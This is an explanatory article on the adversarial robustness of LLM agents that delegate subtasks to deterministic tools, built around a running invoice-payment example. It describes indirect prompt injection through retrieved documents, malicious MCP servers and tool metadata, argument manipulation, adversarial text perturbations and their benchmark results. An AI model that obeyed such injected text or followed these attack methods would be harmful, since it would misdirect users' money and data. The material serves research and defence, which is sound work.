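# Adversarial robustness of LLM agents that delegate subtasks to deterministic tools

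## What is a tool-using agent, and who can attack it?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one fragment at a time, following statistical patterns learned in training. On its own, it can describe a bank transfer but cannot make one, and it adds numbers by producing digits that are likely to come next. Developers address both limits by connecting the model to ordinary software tools such as a calculator, a logic solver, a database or a payment service. Most of these tools are *deterministic*, meaning they return the same output for the same arguments and the same stored data. An *agent* is a language model run in a loop where it can call these tools and read their results. A model that answers without calling any tool is an *unaided model*.

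Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps giving correct results and doing what its user asked while someone deliberately tries to make it fail. In their survey *Tool Learning with Foundation Models*, Qin, Hu and colleagues (2023) argued that tools improve robustness. Whether tools do so in a given agent depends on which parts of the agent the attacker can reach.

A user might ask an assistant to pay an invoice with three lines, for 1,240, 385 and 975. The assistant opens the file, adds the lines with a calculator, and sends the total, 2,600, to the supplier through a payment service. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test environment for agents, includes a similar task in which a user asks for the payment of a bill stored in a text file.

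### What the model gets to see of a tool

The model receives the calculator's *tool metadata*, never its code. The metadata consists of a name, a plain-language description, and an *argument schema*, which lists the values the tool needs and the type of each. For example, one sample tool in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) has the name "calculate_sum", the description "Add two numbers", and a schema that requires two numbers, a and b.

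To use a tool, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request containing a tool name and arguments. The model only writes the request; a host program reads it, runs the corresponding code and puts the result back into the conversation. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness and defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of its developer documentation, describes the loop. The host sends the model the conversation and the list of tools. If the reply contains a tool call, the host executes it, appends the result and sends everything back. The loop stops when a reply contains no tool call, normally because the model has written its final answer.

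Each application once had to connect to its tools in its own way. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard that lets outside servers offer tools to agents. A client inside the host application asks a server for its list of tools, passes the metadata to the model, and forwards the model's calls to the server. When MCP's maintainers published the current revision in July 2026, they counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This matters for security because the tool descriptions an agent works from may come from a company its user has never heard of.

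### One tool call in five stages

The call to the calculator begins with the *choice of tool*. The model has the user's request, the text of the invoice and the metadata of three tools, and it must choose the calculator rather than call the payment service or do the sum unaided. The next step is *formalisation*, which turns natural language into arguments. The model must find the three amounts, leave out the invoice number and the date, and write the amounts as numbers.

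Both of these stages are neural. Qin and colleagues describe them with a probability formula, which for a call to a single tool comes down to a product:

P(call | context) = P(tool | context) × P(arguments | tool, context)

The context contains the user's request, the earlier steps and the tool outputs so far. It appears in both factors, so a sentence in the invoice can change which tool the model picks, which arguments it writes, or both.

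*Execution* is ordinary code. The calculator receives 1240, 385 and 975 and returns 2600, and the wording of the invoice doesn't affect this step. Many hosts also check the arguments against the schema before running the tool. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, strict mode guarantees that arguments match the schema, which rules out missing values and values of the wrong type, but not wrong numbers. If the model writes 1420 instead of 1240, the call passes the check, and the calculator correctly adds the numbers it receives and returns 2780.

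The fourth stage, the *return of the result*, is also ordinary code. The host copies the tool's output and any error messages into the conversation. The MCP specification advises clients to show the model errors that arise while a tool runs, so that it can correct its arguments and try again. The model therefore receives text as well as numbers, and it is supposed to act on some of that text.

The last stage is *narration*, in which the model restates the result for the user. This stage is neural again. In a worked example from Anthropic, a weather tool returns a temperature of 59°F and "mostly cloudy". The model's answer repeats both, then adds that the day is fairly cool and the user may want a light jacket. That advice is harmless, but it wasn't in the tool's result. The mechanism also doesn't guarantee that the figure in the answer matches the figure in the result.

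Real tasks chain several calls, and the model passes results from one call to the next. With the two-number calculator from the specification, the invoice would need two calls, and the model would have to copy the subtotal of 1,625 from the first result into the second call. The calculator in the invoice example avoids that step by taking all three amounts at once. But in the basic loop, the model still has to copy the total of 2,600 into the call to the payment service, so a number computed by deterministic code passes through a neural network before it reaches the bank.

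### Four kinds of tool

Tools for *pure calculation*, such as calculators, unit converters and logic solvers, produce output that depends only on their arguments, and they have no side effects. A bad call returns the right answer to the wrong question, which can cause damage only through what the agent does with that answer.

*Interpreters* run code or queries that the model has written. The MCP specification also has an example of this kind, "execute_sql", whose main argument is a string containing a database query. A schema can check that the argument is a string, but the effect on the database depends on the string's content. The same tool may read a table in one call and delete it in the next.

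*Readers* fetch outside content, such as files, web pages, emails and calendar entries. *Acting tools* change something in the world by paying, sending, booking or deleting. Xu's (2026) survey of agent designs, *AI Agent Systems*, ranks actions by how hard they are to reverse, from read-only queries to payments, and recommends extra verification or human confirmation for those hardest to reverse.

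This sorting is rough, since a tool that runs shell commands is an interpreter that can also read and act. Tools that contain neural networks do not fit it at all, and the argument from determinism does not apply to them. In MCP, a server can describe the same differences with optional hints that mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or able to reach outside a closed domain. A tool without hints gets the riskiest value for each by default.

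The word "deterministic" misleads most easily when applied to tools that read data. The assistant's file reader is as deterministic as its calculator, and it returns the same characters each time it opens the same invoice. But the supplier wrote those characters. If they include a sentence telling the assistant to use a different bank account, the file reader returns that sentence unchanged. A tool is deterministic if its arguments and stored data fix its output, regardless of who supplied the data.

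How dangerous this is depends on the other tools in the session. In a March 2026 blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) discuss what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that has all three can leak data to anyone able to place text where the agent will read it. The post cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine. The invoice assistant has a similar problem on a small scale. A hostile invoice could spoil its answer, and if the assistant has access to the payment service, the invoice could cost the user money.

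### Who controls which part

Four parts of the system are open to an attacker who has no access to the model itself.

| What the attacker controls | Who may be in that position | What it takes | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's question | Anyone who can write to the agent, or whose text the user pastes in | An account, or a user who copies text | A request whose wording leads the model to the wrong lines |
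| Retrieved content | A supplier, the sender of an email, the owner of a web page | The ability to send or publish a document | Text inside the invoice |
| Tool metadata | The operator of a tool server | A user who connects that server | A misleading description of the calculator |
| The tool's code | The same operator, or an intruder on the server | A connected server, or a break-in | A calculator that returns a false total |

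Retrieved content is the easiest of these positions for an attacker to reach, since suppliers routinely send invoices. The two positions on the server require a user to install something, though the user may not need much persuading. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for attacks through MCP, assumes an attacker who runs a malicious server and advertises it on a third-party platform. This attacker can write every part of the server's tools, including names, descriptions, parameters and responses, and can plant text in outside sources that the agent will retrieve. The attacker cannot alter the model or the user's query. The paper groups its twelve types of attack by whether they occur while the agent is planning, filling in a call or handling a response.

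Metadata has its own row because it can affect the model before any tool code runs. The client puts the names and descriptions of all available tools in the model's instructions at the start, so a hostile description reaches the model even if the agent never calls the tool. MCP's hints don't prevent this, because the server writes them. A server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete files, so the specification requires clients to distrust hints from servers they do not already trust.

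An attacker who controls the tool's code doesn't need to confuse the model, because they can make the tool return wrong results. A calculator that always adds 100 to the total is still deterministic, so the case for deterministic tools assumes that their code isn't malicious.

Attackers can also tamper with the model, for instance by planting examples in its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists several such attacks, which also affect models without tools.

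### Perturbation and injection

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to an input that should not affect the right answer but makes the model err. The best-known cases come from images. Vassilev and colleagues describe altered stop signs that vision systems classified as speed limit signs. In the invoice, the supplier might write one amount out in words, or add a remark about 410 units that the firm ordered last year. Either way, the firm still owes 2,600. If the model sends 410 to the calculator along with the invoice amounts, the perturbation has worked.

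*Prompt injection* is attacker-written text that a model treats as an instruction. The attacker wants the agent to pursue another goal and may not care whether it answers the original task correctly. An injection is *direct* when it comes through the user's own input and overrides the developer's standing instructions. The user is then the attacker, and the company operating the agent usually bears the damage. An injection is *indirect* when it arrives through content that the agent reads while carrying out an innocent request, which makes the user the victim. Debenedetti and colleagues trace the weakness to language models working directly on text, with no formal way of telling instructions from data.

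A careful human clerk would arrive at 2,600 from the perturbed invoice, and would ignore an injection as an odd sentence addressed to some piece of software. If the supplier bills 9,750 for goods worth 975, the clerk may well pay, and so may the agent, but that is ordinary fraud and belongs to neither category. The distinction is less clear when an invoice states a new account number without any instruction attached. The agent then makes a payment with a value the attacker chose, which is *argument manipulation* (sometimes called parameter poisoning), but many human clerks have been deceived in the same way.

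### Counting successes

The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. *Benign utility* is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. To measure such rates, the AgentDojo benchmark pairs each of the 16 user tasks in its banking section with each of 9 attacker goals, giving 144 of the 629 cases in the benchmark's first version. After every run, fixed code inspects the simulated accounts. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that this code checks whether the money moved or the email went out, and that no language model acts as judge. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this design because an injection strong enough to fool the agent could also fool a judging model.

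Attack success rate and benign utility mean little separately. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks. Experiments in *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark that builds on AgentDojo, put PIGuard, a detector for injected text, in front of the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The success rate of a fixed set of attacks fell from below 10 per cent to zero, but benign utility also fell, from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent. Attacks generated by the benchmark still succeeded in 8.2 per cent of cases, more often than the fixed attacks had without the detector. A defence can look perfect against attacks that weren't adjusted to it, so a better test is an *adaptive attack*, one whose designer knows the defence.

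A low attack success rate may also mean that the agent failed to act or wasn't capable enough to carry out the attack. In the trials for *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of one defence against prompt injection, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default instructions. The experimenters found in the logs that the agent had often put off financial actions because the request left details open, so they added an instruction telling it that it had enough information to act. Debenedetti and colleagues had earlier found that weak models from 2024 often tried to follow an injected instruction but failed to complete it.

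Definitions of attack success also differ, and *Render Before Reading* uses two. In its AgentDojo runs, the strict criterion requires the agent to carry out the attacker's goal with the right arguments, which in the invoice task would mean paying the attacker's account. In a simpler test, an attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's chosen tool, whatever the arguments. Figures under the second definition will tend to be higher, so they are not comparable with figures under the first.

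The risk also depends on how much the user's request leaves to the agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, the attacks in *AutoDojo* succeeded in 66.7 per cent of the banking cases where the user had left most to the agent, and in 13.9 per cent of those where the user had specified everything. "Pay this invoice" relies on the document to supply both the amount and the account, so the invoice task is probably among the more vulnerable.

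## How do small changes to a text mislead a neural model?

An attacker who perturbs a text starts from an input x that the model f answers correctly, and looks for a second input x′ that meets three conditions:

x′ is close to x,  y(x′) = y(x),  f(x′) ≠ f(x)

y(x) is the right answer to x. In the invoice task, x′ could be the invoice plus the remark about last year's 410 units, since the right total is still 2,600. In a *targeted* attack, f(x′) must also equal a wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance.

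The second condition is the hard one to check. Changing 1,240 to 1,420 on the invoice also changes the model's answer, and it should. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaced the condition with one that a program can compute:

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε

Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest score that still counts as close. The score is a proxy for whether two texts have the same right answer, but a high score doesn't guarantee that they do. In an example from the paper, a text mentions a running kid, and the model has to judge whether "a kid is running" follows from it. If the attack changes "kid" to "girl", the new sentence is still similar to the original but no longer follows from the text, so a model that changes its answer is correct.

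### What counts as close

An attacker can shift every pixel in an image by an amount too small to see. Text does not allow such small changes, since adding even one "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Researchers therefore define closeness between texts in several ways.

The smallest changes affect single characters, through misspellings or odd capital letters. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which irregular capitals in a scheduling problem's description led a coding model to write a different algorithm. Other attacks swap words for synonyms, paraphrase the whole text, or add a sentence without changing the original words. Adding a sentence is the easiest for a supplier to do, and the right answer stays the same as long as the sentence is irrelevant.

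It is much harder to be sure that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. In *CHAIN-OF-CODE COLLAPSE*, Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 programming problems, for instance as stories, as games or with extra constraints that should make no difference. A second model scored how well each rewrite kept the original logic, on a scale from 1 to 10. Stories averaged 8.89, but rewrites with extra constraints averaged only 3.82. Across models and types of rewrite, the change in accuracy ranged from a 42.1 per cent loss to a 35.3 per cent gain. The gains suggest that wording itself affects accuracy, but some of the losses may come from rewrites that changed the problem.

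### Two attacks from 2019

Qin and colleagues argued in 2023 that tools make a system more robust, citing two attacks published in 2019 as their evidence that neural models are weak.

Jin and colleagues built the first of these attacks, TextFooler. It targeted classifiers, which sort a text into one of a few categories. The strongest was a 110-million-parameter version of BERT, a language model from 2018. The attacker doesn't need to see inside the model, only to submit texts and read the predicted category and its confidence score. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and uses the changes in score to rank the words by importance. It then works down the ranking, trying synonyms that roughly preserve the grammar and overall meaning, until the prediction changes. In one film review, replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" reversed the classifier's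 prediction.

The table gives BERT's accuracy before and after the attack, on 1,000 test examples per task.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence (MR) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDB) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Customer reviews (Yelp) | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
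| News topics (AG's News) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Real or fake news (Fake News) | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

Most of the drop in accuracy came from choosing which words to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words at random, BERT still classified 68.3 per cent of the one-sentence film reviews correctly, against 11.5 per cent under the full attack. The attack also had to be tailored to each model. Two other classifiers correctly classified about 85 per cent of the altered full-length reviews that had fooled BERT. Adding altered texts to BERT's training data helped only a little, raising accuracy under attack from 11.5 to 18.7 per cent on the one-sentence reviews and from 4.0 to 8.3 per cent on SNLI.

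Human judges labelled a sample of original and altered texts. They gave both versions the same label in 92 per cent of cases for short film reviews and 85 per cent for SNLI. Some of BERT's changed answers on SNLI were therefore probably not errors, but far too few to explain the fall in its accuracy from 89.4 to 4.0 per cent.

TextFooler has to start afresh with every text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings that would change the prediction for almost any text. They stated the aim as an optimisation problem:

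t* = argmin over t of E[ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ]

The attacker puts the string t in front of the text x to make the model give the wrong answer ỹ. The loss L is small when the model gives that answer, and E averages the loss over many texts. Finding t requires the model's gradients, which show how the loss responds to each part of the input, so the attacker needs full access to some model. Anyone can then use the finished string without access to a model's internals.

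Adding three meaningless words to film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. In SNLI pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence cut accuracy from about 89 per cent to below 0.2 per cent in the two models used to search for such words. In a third model, not used in the search, accuracy fell from 90.9 to 0.5 per cent. Accuracy fell much less on pairs whose sentences contradicted each other, where the most effective added words lowered it by between 8 and 19 points on average in the three models.

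Wallace and colleagues also planted strings in passages that a model reads to answer a question, as the invoice assistant reads an invoice. For "who" questions, one string made the target model return the planted name in 48.3 per cent of cases. The same string worked on three other models in only 4.2 to 21.9 per cent of cases. A filter or a human reader might have noticed such nonsensical strings, but *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) described triggers that people found natural.

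All these attacked models were small and trained for one narrow task. Current language models write free-form answers and often work through intermediate steps first, so we can't assume the 2019 figures apply to them.

### Misleading text inside a program

In *CODECRASH*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 language models on 1,279 short Python programs, mostly by asking what a program would output. They altered the programs without changing what the code computes, and ran every altered version to check that it still worked. Running the code largely settles whether the right answer has changed, while studies of the synonym attacks relied on similarity scores and human judges.

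Lam and colleagues made structural changes to programs by renaming variables, rewriting conditions in a roundabout way and inserting code that never runs. Models that answered directly, without intermediate steps, scored 14.0 percentage points lower on average when all three changes were combined. Lam and colleagues also added false text. Comments that described the code wrongly lowered scores by 13.5 points, and the same kind of message in print statements lowered them by 13.3. A false but plausible hint about the result lowered scores by 11.1 points on average, and by 17.8 on the harder of the two sets of programs, which contained human-written solutions to LeetCode problems.

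The next table shows accuracy on that harder set. "Step by step" means the prompt told the model to reason before answering. The last three are *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of intermediate steps without being told to.

| Model | Original program | False comments | False hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 64.5% | 45.7% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 94.4% | 87.5% | 94.8% |
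| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 67.8% | 39.7% | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 92.1% | 70.2% | 90.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0% | 94.4% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | 94.4% | 97.9% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 recovered almost completely from false hints when they worked step by step, and DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B barely reacted to them. But o3-mini lost 28 points at high effort and 20 at low effort, so training a model to reason evidently doesn't guarantee that it will resist a wrong suggestion.

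Lam and colleagues tried telling models to ignore the comments. GPT-4o's direct accuracy with false comments barely changed, from 45.7 to 45.9 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 gained more when it also worked step by step, rising from 70.2 to 82.1 per cent, but that was still 10 points below its accuracy on clean programs.

Step-by-step prompting does not always make models more robust. Misleading print statements cut Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy by 32 per cent when it answered directly and by 42 per cent when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues tested six models on two sets of coding tasks and also found no uniform benefit. In their tests, models prompted to reason were more robust to structural changes but less robust to noise in individual characters.

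### Irrelevant text and reasoning models

Maths problems offer a simple way to test the effect of irrelevant text, because the solution depends only on the problem. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) searched for sentences that could be added after any maths problem and lead a reasoning model to the wrong answer. Querying a reasoning model thousands of times is slow and expensive, so they ran their search method, CatAttack, on the cheaper DeepSeek-V3 and then tested the sentences it found on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

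The search found a successful alteration for 574 of 1,618 problems, and 114 of these altered problems also led R1 to give wrong answers. When people checked the 114, only 60 per cent had kept their original meaning, and R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80 per cent of those. Roughly half of the apparent successes were therefore genuine, so attack success figures that nobody has checked by hand may be too high.

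Rajeev and colleagues kept three sentences that can mislead a model without referring to the problem. One gives general financial advice, another is trivia about cats, and the third is a question suggesting a specific wrong number. Over 225 problems, these sentences raised R1's error rate from 1.5 to 4.5 per cent. The error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose from about 2.8 to 8.0 per cent.

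The paper's first version, from March 2025, describes this as an increase of more than 300 per cent, but a tripled rate is an increase of 200 per cent. The combined figure also counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences misled the model. No single sentence more than doubled either model's error rate, although the abstract claims that the one about cats did. The effect on R1 was about seven extra wrong answers in 225 problems, which matters for a system that handles thousands of invoices but is much smaller than the effect on BERT.

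Attaching one of these sentences also made 28 per cent of R1's responses, and 26 per cent of those from OpenAI's o1, more than one and a half times as long. An attacker can thus raise the cost of running a model even when its answers stay correct.

Longer distractions do more harm. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on 11 existing task sets, adding an irrelevant document, an unrelated chat history or a distractor written to resemble the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 84.4 to 72.0 per cent with a random document attached. Its score on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 87.7 to 81.3 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 lost 6 points on AIME with random documents but 35 with distractors that resembled the question.

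Such look-alikes did even more harm on tasks that require the model to consult documents. On one set of these tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 84 to 33 per cent. This is weaker evidence about perturbations in the strict sense, because a document that resembles the real evidence can also mislead a careful person.

Lee and colleagues report losses of up to 80 per cent, but that figure depends heavily on how they averaged the scores. The 80 per cent loss is for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which scored 0.8 per cent on one task. They used the harmonic mean, which one very low score can drag down. With an ordinary average of the same 11 scores, the loss is about 45 per cent.

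Two studies in Bangla tested distractors more like the supplier's remark about 410 units. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 each lost about 20 per cent of their accuracy when a school problem included two irrelevant details about the situation. *DAGGER* (2026) compared types of distractor and found that quantities belonging to some other person or object reduced accuracy the most. Reasoning models lost between 14 and 20 points, and one small model without reasoning training dropped from 53.7 to 13.0 per cent. The reasoning models also used about five times as many tokens, the text fragments a model reads and writes. Models tend to be trained on less Bangla than English, so the losses may be smaller in English.

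### Which weaknesses have shrunk

R1's loss of 3 points on maths problems, compared with BERT's loss of some 75 points on short film reviews, doesn't show that the problem has nearly gone, because the two attacks differ too much. TextFooler searched each text for the words that most affected BERT's prediction, and used BERT's confidence scores to guide the search. CatAttack attached the same three sentences, found by a search on another model, to every problem. R1 might do much worse against an attacker who tailored each sentence to the problem and to R1 itself.

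Comparisons within one experiment are safer than comparisons between experiments. In the tests by Lam and colleagues, models that answered directly lost 14.0 points on average under the combined structural changes, while no reasoning model, which works through a program before answering, lost more than 1.8. With misleading print statements, reasoning models lost less than 4 points and the others lost 13.3. Larger models also generally withstood the changes better than smaller ones of the same family. Scrambled code and plainly irrelevant messages are therefore much less effective against reasoning models.

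False text that bears on the question has remained more effective as an attack. The hint that lowered o3-mini's score by 28 points was about the result the model had to find, and the most effective of the three CatAttack sentences suggested a number. The supplier's 410 units have the same advantage because they look like part of the sum. Accuracy on clean tasks does not reliably predict which models resist such text. Lee and colleagues found that look-alike distractors lowered gpt-oss-120b's average score less than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, though gpt-oss-120b started from a lower score. The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, so the results may not hold for later ones.

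### Why the errors arise

One explanation is that models learn patterns that happen to go with the right answer in their training data. If most SNLI pairs with "nobody" in the second sentence are contradictions, a model can score well by reacting to that word and paying little attention to how the sentences relate. Wallace and colleagues found that their triggers match known biases of this kind in SNLI. Learning such patterns would also explain why the model's answers were so hard to change on pairs that were already contradictions.

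The experiments on code gave similar results. Renaming functions and variables lowered the scores of models that answered directly by 8.2 points on programs written by people, but by only 2.4 on synthetic programs, whose functions already had uninformative names. The models had apparently been relying on the names to infer what the code does. In its survey of earlier work, *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) reports a similar diagnosis for mathematics, including tests such as GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus, which alter school problems. Studies of the causes attribute the errors to reliance on surface wording or familiar lines of argument instead of stable abstract reasoning.

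A rival explanation holds that many of these patterns are real regularities that people don't use, rather than accidents of the data. If reviews that mention a certain actor are more often negative, the name predicts the verdict of new reviews too, even though no reader would treat the name itself as a verdict. On this view, the model's reliance on such patterns looks like an error only because people define "the same meaning" by the features they do use.

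If the patterns are quirks of a dataset, better data should remove them, and a model that relies on them should also fail on ordinary new texts. If they are genuine regularities, more data of the same kind would strengthen them, and the model could be accurate on every normal test and still be open to attack. BERT's small gains from training on altered texts fit the second explanation but don't rule out the first, because Jin and colleagues also trained it on the original data, so it could still learn any quirks there.

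Neither explanation fits every failure of a reasoning model. Lam and colleagues examined QwQ-32B's four worst cases, out of 479, in which a false hint drove the response past 32,000 tokens. The model first worked out the correct output. The hint then led it to recheck repeatedly, invent explanations, and finally repeat "Hmm" more than 12,000 times. A shortcut can't explain this, because the model had already reasoned its way to the answer.

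Lee and colleagues partly explain such cases. Under distraction, accuracy fell as the chains of reasoning grew longer, and models that answered wrongly had given more weight to the distracting text in their attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input. This is a correlation, and a model already going wrong for another reason might also return to the distractor more often. But the finding is consistent with how a reasoning model works, since each step becomes part of the input for the next. Once 410 has entered the working, the model reads it again as one of its own intermediate results.

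## Why might a deterministic tool be harder to mislead?

If a few changed words can flip a neural model's answer, one remedy is to have ordinary software produce the answer instead. Qin and colleagues make this argument in one paragraph of their 2023 survey, headed "Improved Robustness". It has three steps:

1. Slight changes to an input can flip a neural model's prediction, because such models rely heavily on statistical patterns in their training data.
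2. Tools are built for a specific use, and they "may be agnostic to the input perturbation".
3. Adding tools to a model therefore makes the whole system more robust and reduces the risk of malicious attacks.

The paragraph cites TextFooler and the universal triggers to show that neural models are weak, which is good evidence, at least about the models of 2019. It cites nothing for its claim about tools. It first makes that claim with a "may", but the next sentence states outright that tools are more resistant to attacks.

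A calculator used to process an invoice is clearly hard to mislead with text, because it never receives the invoice's wording. The argument is weaker for the whole agent, since a neural model still reads the invoice and writes the numbers for the calculator, and the user's answer depends on both.

Deterministic tools are also poorly suited to defending against the two cited attacks. A calculator cannot judge a film review. A logic solver can check whether one sentence follows from another, but only after a model has translated both into formulas, and a misleading synonym could make the translation wrong.

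### What the survey tested

Qin and colleagues measured how often two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, completed tasks with 18 tools. None of the tests involved an attack. At least two of the tools, a machine translator and an image generator, were themselves neural networks.

The calculator results are still relevant to the argument. The models solved 266 math word problems from the ASDiv dataset, with a calculator that could add, subtract, multiply and divide.

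| Model | No tool | Calculator, instructions only | Calculator, with examples of its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 85.3% | 81.6% | 92.5% |
| ChatGPT | 91.7% | 74.1% | 92.5% |

ChatGPT scored 17.6 percentage points lower with a calculator than without one when its prompt contained instructions but no examples. The calculator presumably calculated correctly, so the drop must have come from how the model used it. When the prompt included examples, ChatGPT solved two more of the 266 problems with the calculator than it had unaided.

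In one of the survey's results, ChatGPT scored 34.5 per cent on HotpotQA questions without tools and 19.0 per cent with a Wikipedia search tool and examples. This contradicts the survey's conclusion that tools consistently improve performance when the model has seen examples.

Better performance wouldn't prove better robustness. *RoTBench* (2024), a benchmark that adds noise to the tools' surroundings, found that giving models examples raised their scores but did not make them more robust. Tool names substantially affected the models, while people's performance stayed relatively stable. A model may fail to recognise a renamed calculator, even though the calculator still works the same way.

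But Qin and colleagues also warn that tools "could be new attack targets". An attacker could alter a tool's documentation or tamper with the tool itself, for instance by making a news service return biased reports. They add that nobody can predict when a model will call a tool, and that most research on defences covers only the model.

This warning is compatible with the earlier paragraph if that paragraph is only about tools. A calculator can be unaffected by the wording of a question and still be vulnerable to someone who rewrites its manual. But the warning weakens the conclusion about the whole system, since a tool that closes one route to an attacker may open another. The survey doesn't estimate which effect is larger.

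Later surveys repeated the claim that tools make agents more robust. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) notes that slight changes to the input can mislead language models, and describes agents that use tools as more robust. *Tool Learning with Large Language Models* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) lists improved robustness as a benefit of tools, but also lists "Safe and Robust Tool Learning" as an unsolved challenge.

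### Where a perturbation can enter

For a task with one tool call, the agent's answer to a text x is

answer = N(T(A(x)))

A is formalisation, which here includes choosing the tool. T is the tool, and N is narration. A and N are neural, and T is ordinary code.

In *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates a logic puzzle into formulas, a deterministic solver works out the answer, and an interpreter turns the result back into words. On five sets of ordinary problems, the system outperformed plain prompting of the same language model by 39.2 per cent on average. Pan and colleagues guarantee that the reasoning is faithful only if the formulas are correct. For example, one puzzle states that a blue book stands to the right of a yellow one, which becomes blue_book > yellow_book. If the model writes < instead, the solver still reasons correctly, but from a formula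 that misstates the puzzle.

Suppose an attacker replaces x with x′, a perturbed version with the same right answer. Qin and colleagues are right when A(x′) = A(x), because the tool then receives the same arguments and, given the same stored data, returns the same output. For example, the supplier may write "one thousand two hundred and forty" instead of 1,240, but if the model still sends 1240 to the calculator, the result is still 2,600.

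If A(x′) differs from A(x), the tool normally performs the wrong computation accurately. For example, when the model includes the 410 units from last year's order, the calculator returns 3,010, which is 410 too high because addition carries the full error into the total.

A tool sometimes returns the same output for wrong arguments as for the right ones. The order of the amounts doesn't affect a sum, and a model that misreads 1,240 as 1,250 and 385 as 375 still gets the correct total of 2,600. Tools that map more inputs to the same output can tolerate more errors. One that returns only the largest amount would give 1,240 even if the model wrote 957 instead of 975. But this protection depends on the particular function, and determinism alone doesn't provide it.

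The formula makes narration look safer than it is. In the basic agent loop, the model still has the invoice in its context when it writes the answer, so a more accurate version is

answer = N(T(A(x)), x)

Even when the calculator receives the right numbers, the remark about 410 units can affect how the model reports the result. Ordinary code can sometimes prevent this by interpreting the result in the model's place. Pan and colleagues use fixed rules for simple results, such as turning "Entailment" into "true". More complex results may need a language model, for instance to turn a list of positions into the statement that the convertible is the oldest vehicle.

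The best argument for delegation is that a calculator call cannot include tone, emphasis or synonyms, so changes to these cannot affect the calculation if the model picks the right amounts. The call can still include an extra number, so delegation should help more against changes of style than against false or irrelevant quantities.

### An example with invented numbers

Whether delegation helps depends on how accurate each stage is. The figures in this example are invented to show how the stages combine.

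Suppose that an unaided model identifies which amounts to add in 98 per cent of invoices and adds them correctly in 90 per cent of those, while an agent with a calculator writes a correct call for 97 per cent of invoices. The agent's figure is slightly lower than 98 per cent because it must write a valid call as well as identify the amounts. If the calculator makes no mistakes and the agent reports the result correctly in 99 per cent of those cases, the agent gives the right total for about 96 per cent of invoices (0.97 × 0.99), compared with about 88 per cent for the unaided model (0.98 × 0.90).

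| Situation | Unaided model: understanding × arithmetic | Agent: formalisation × execution × narration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoice | 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.88 | 0.97 × 1 × 0.99 = 0.96 |
| Larger numbers | 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.39 | 0.97 × 1 × 0.99 = 0.96 |
| Distracting sentence | 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 | 0.65 × 1 × 0.99 = 0.64 |
| Distracting sentence, better unaided arithmetic | 0.70 × 0.995 = 0.70 | 0.65 × 1 × 0.99 = 0.64 |

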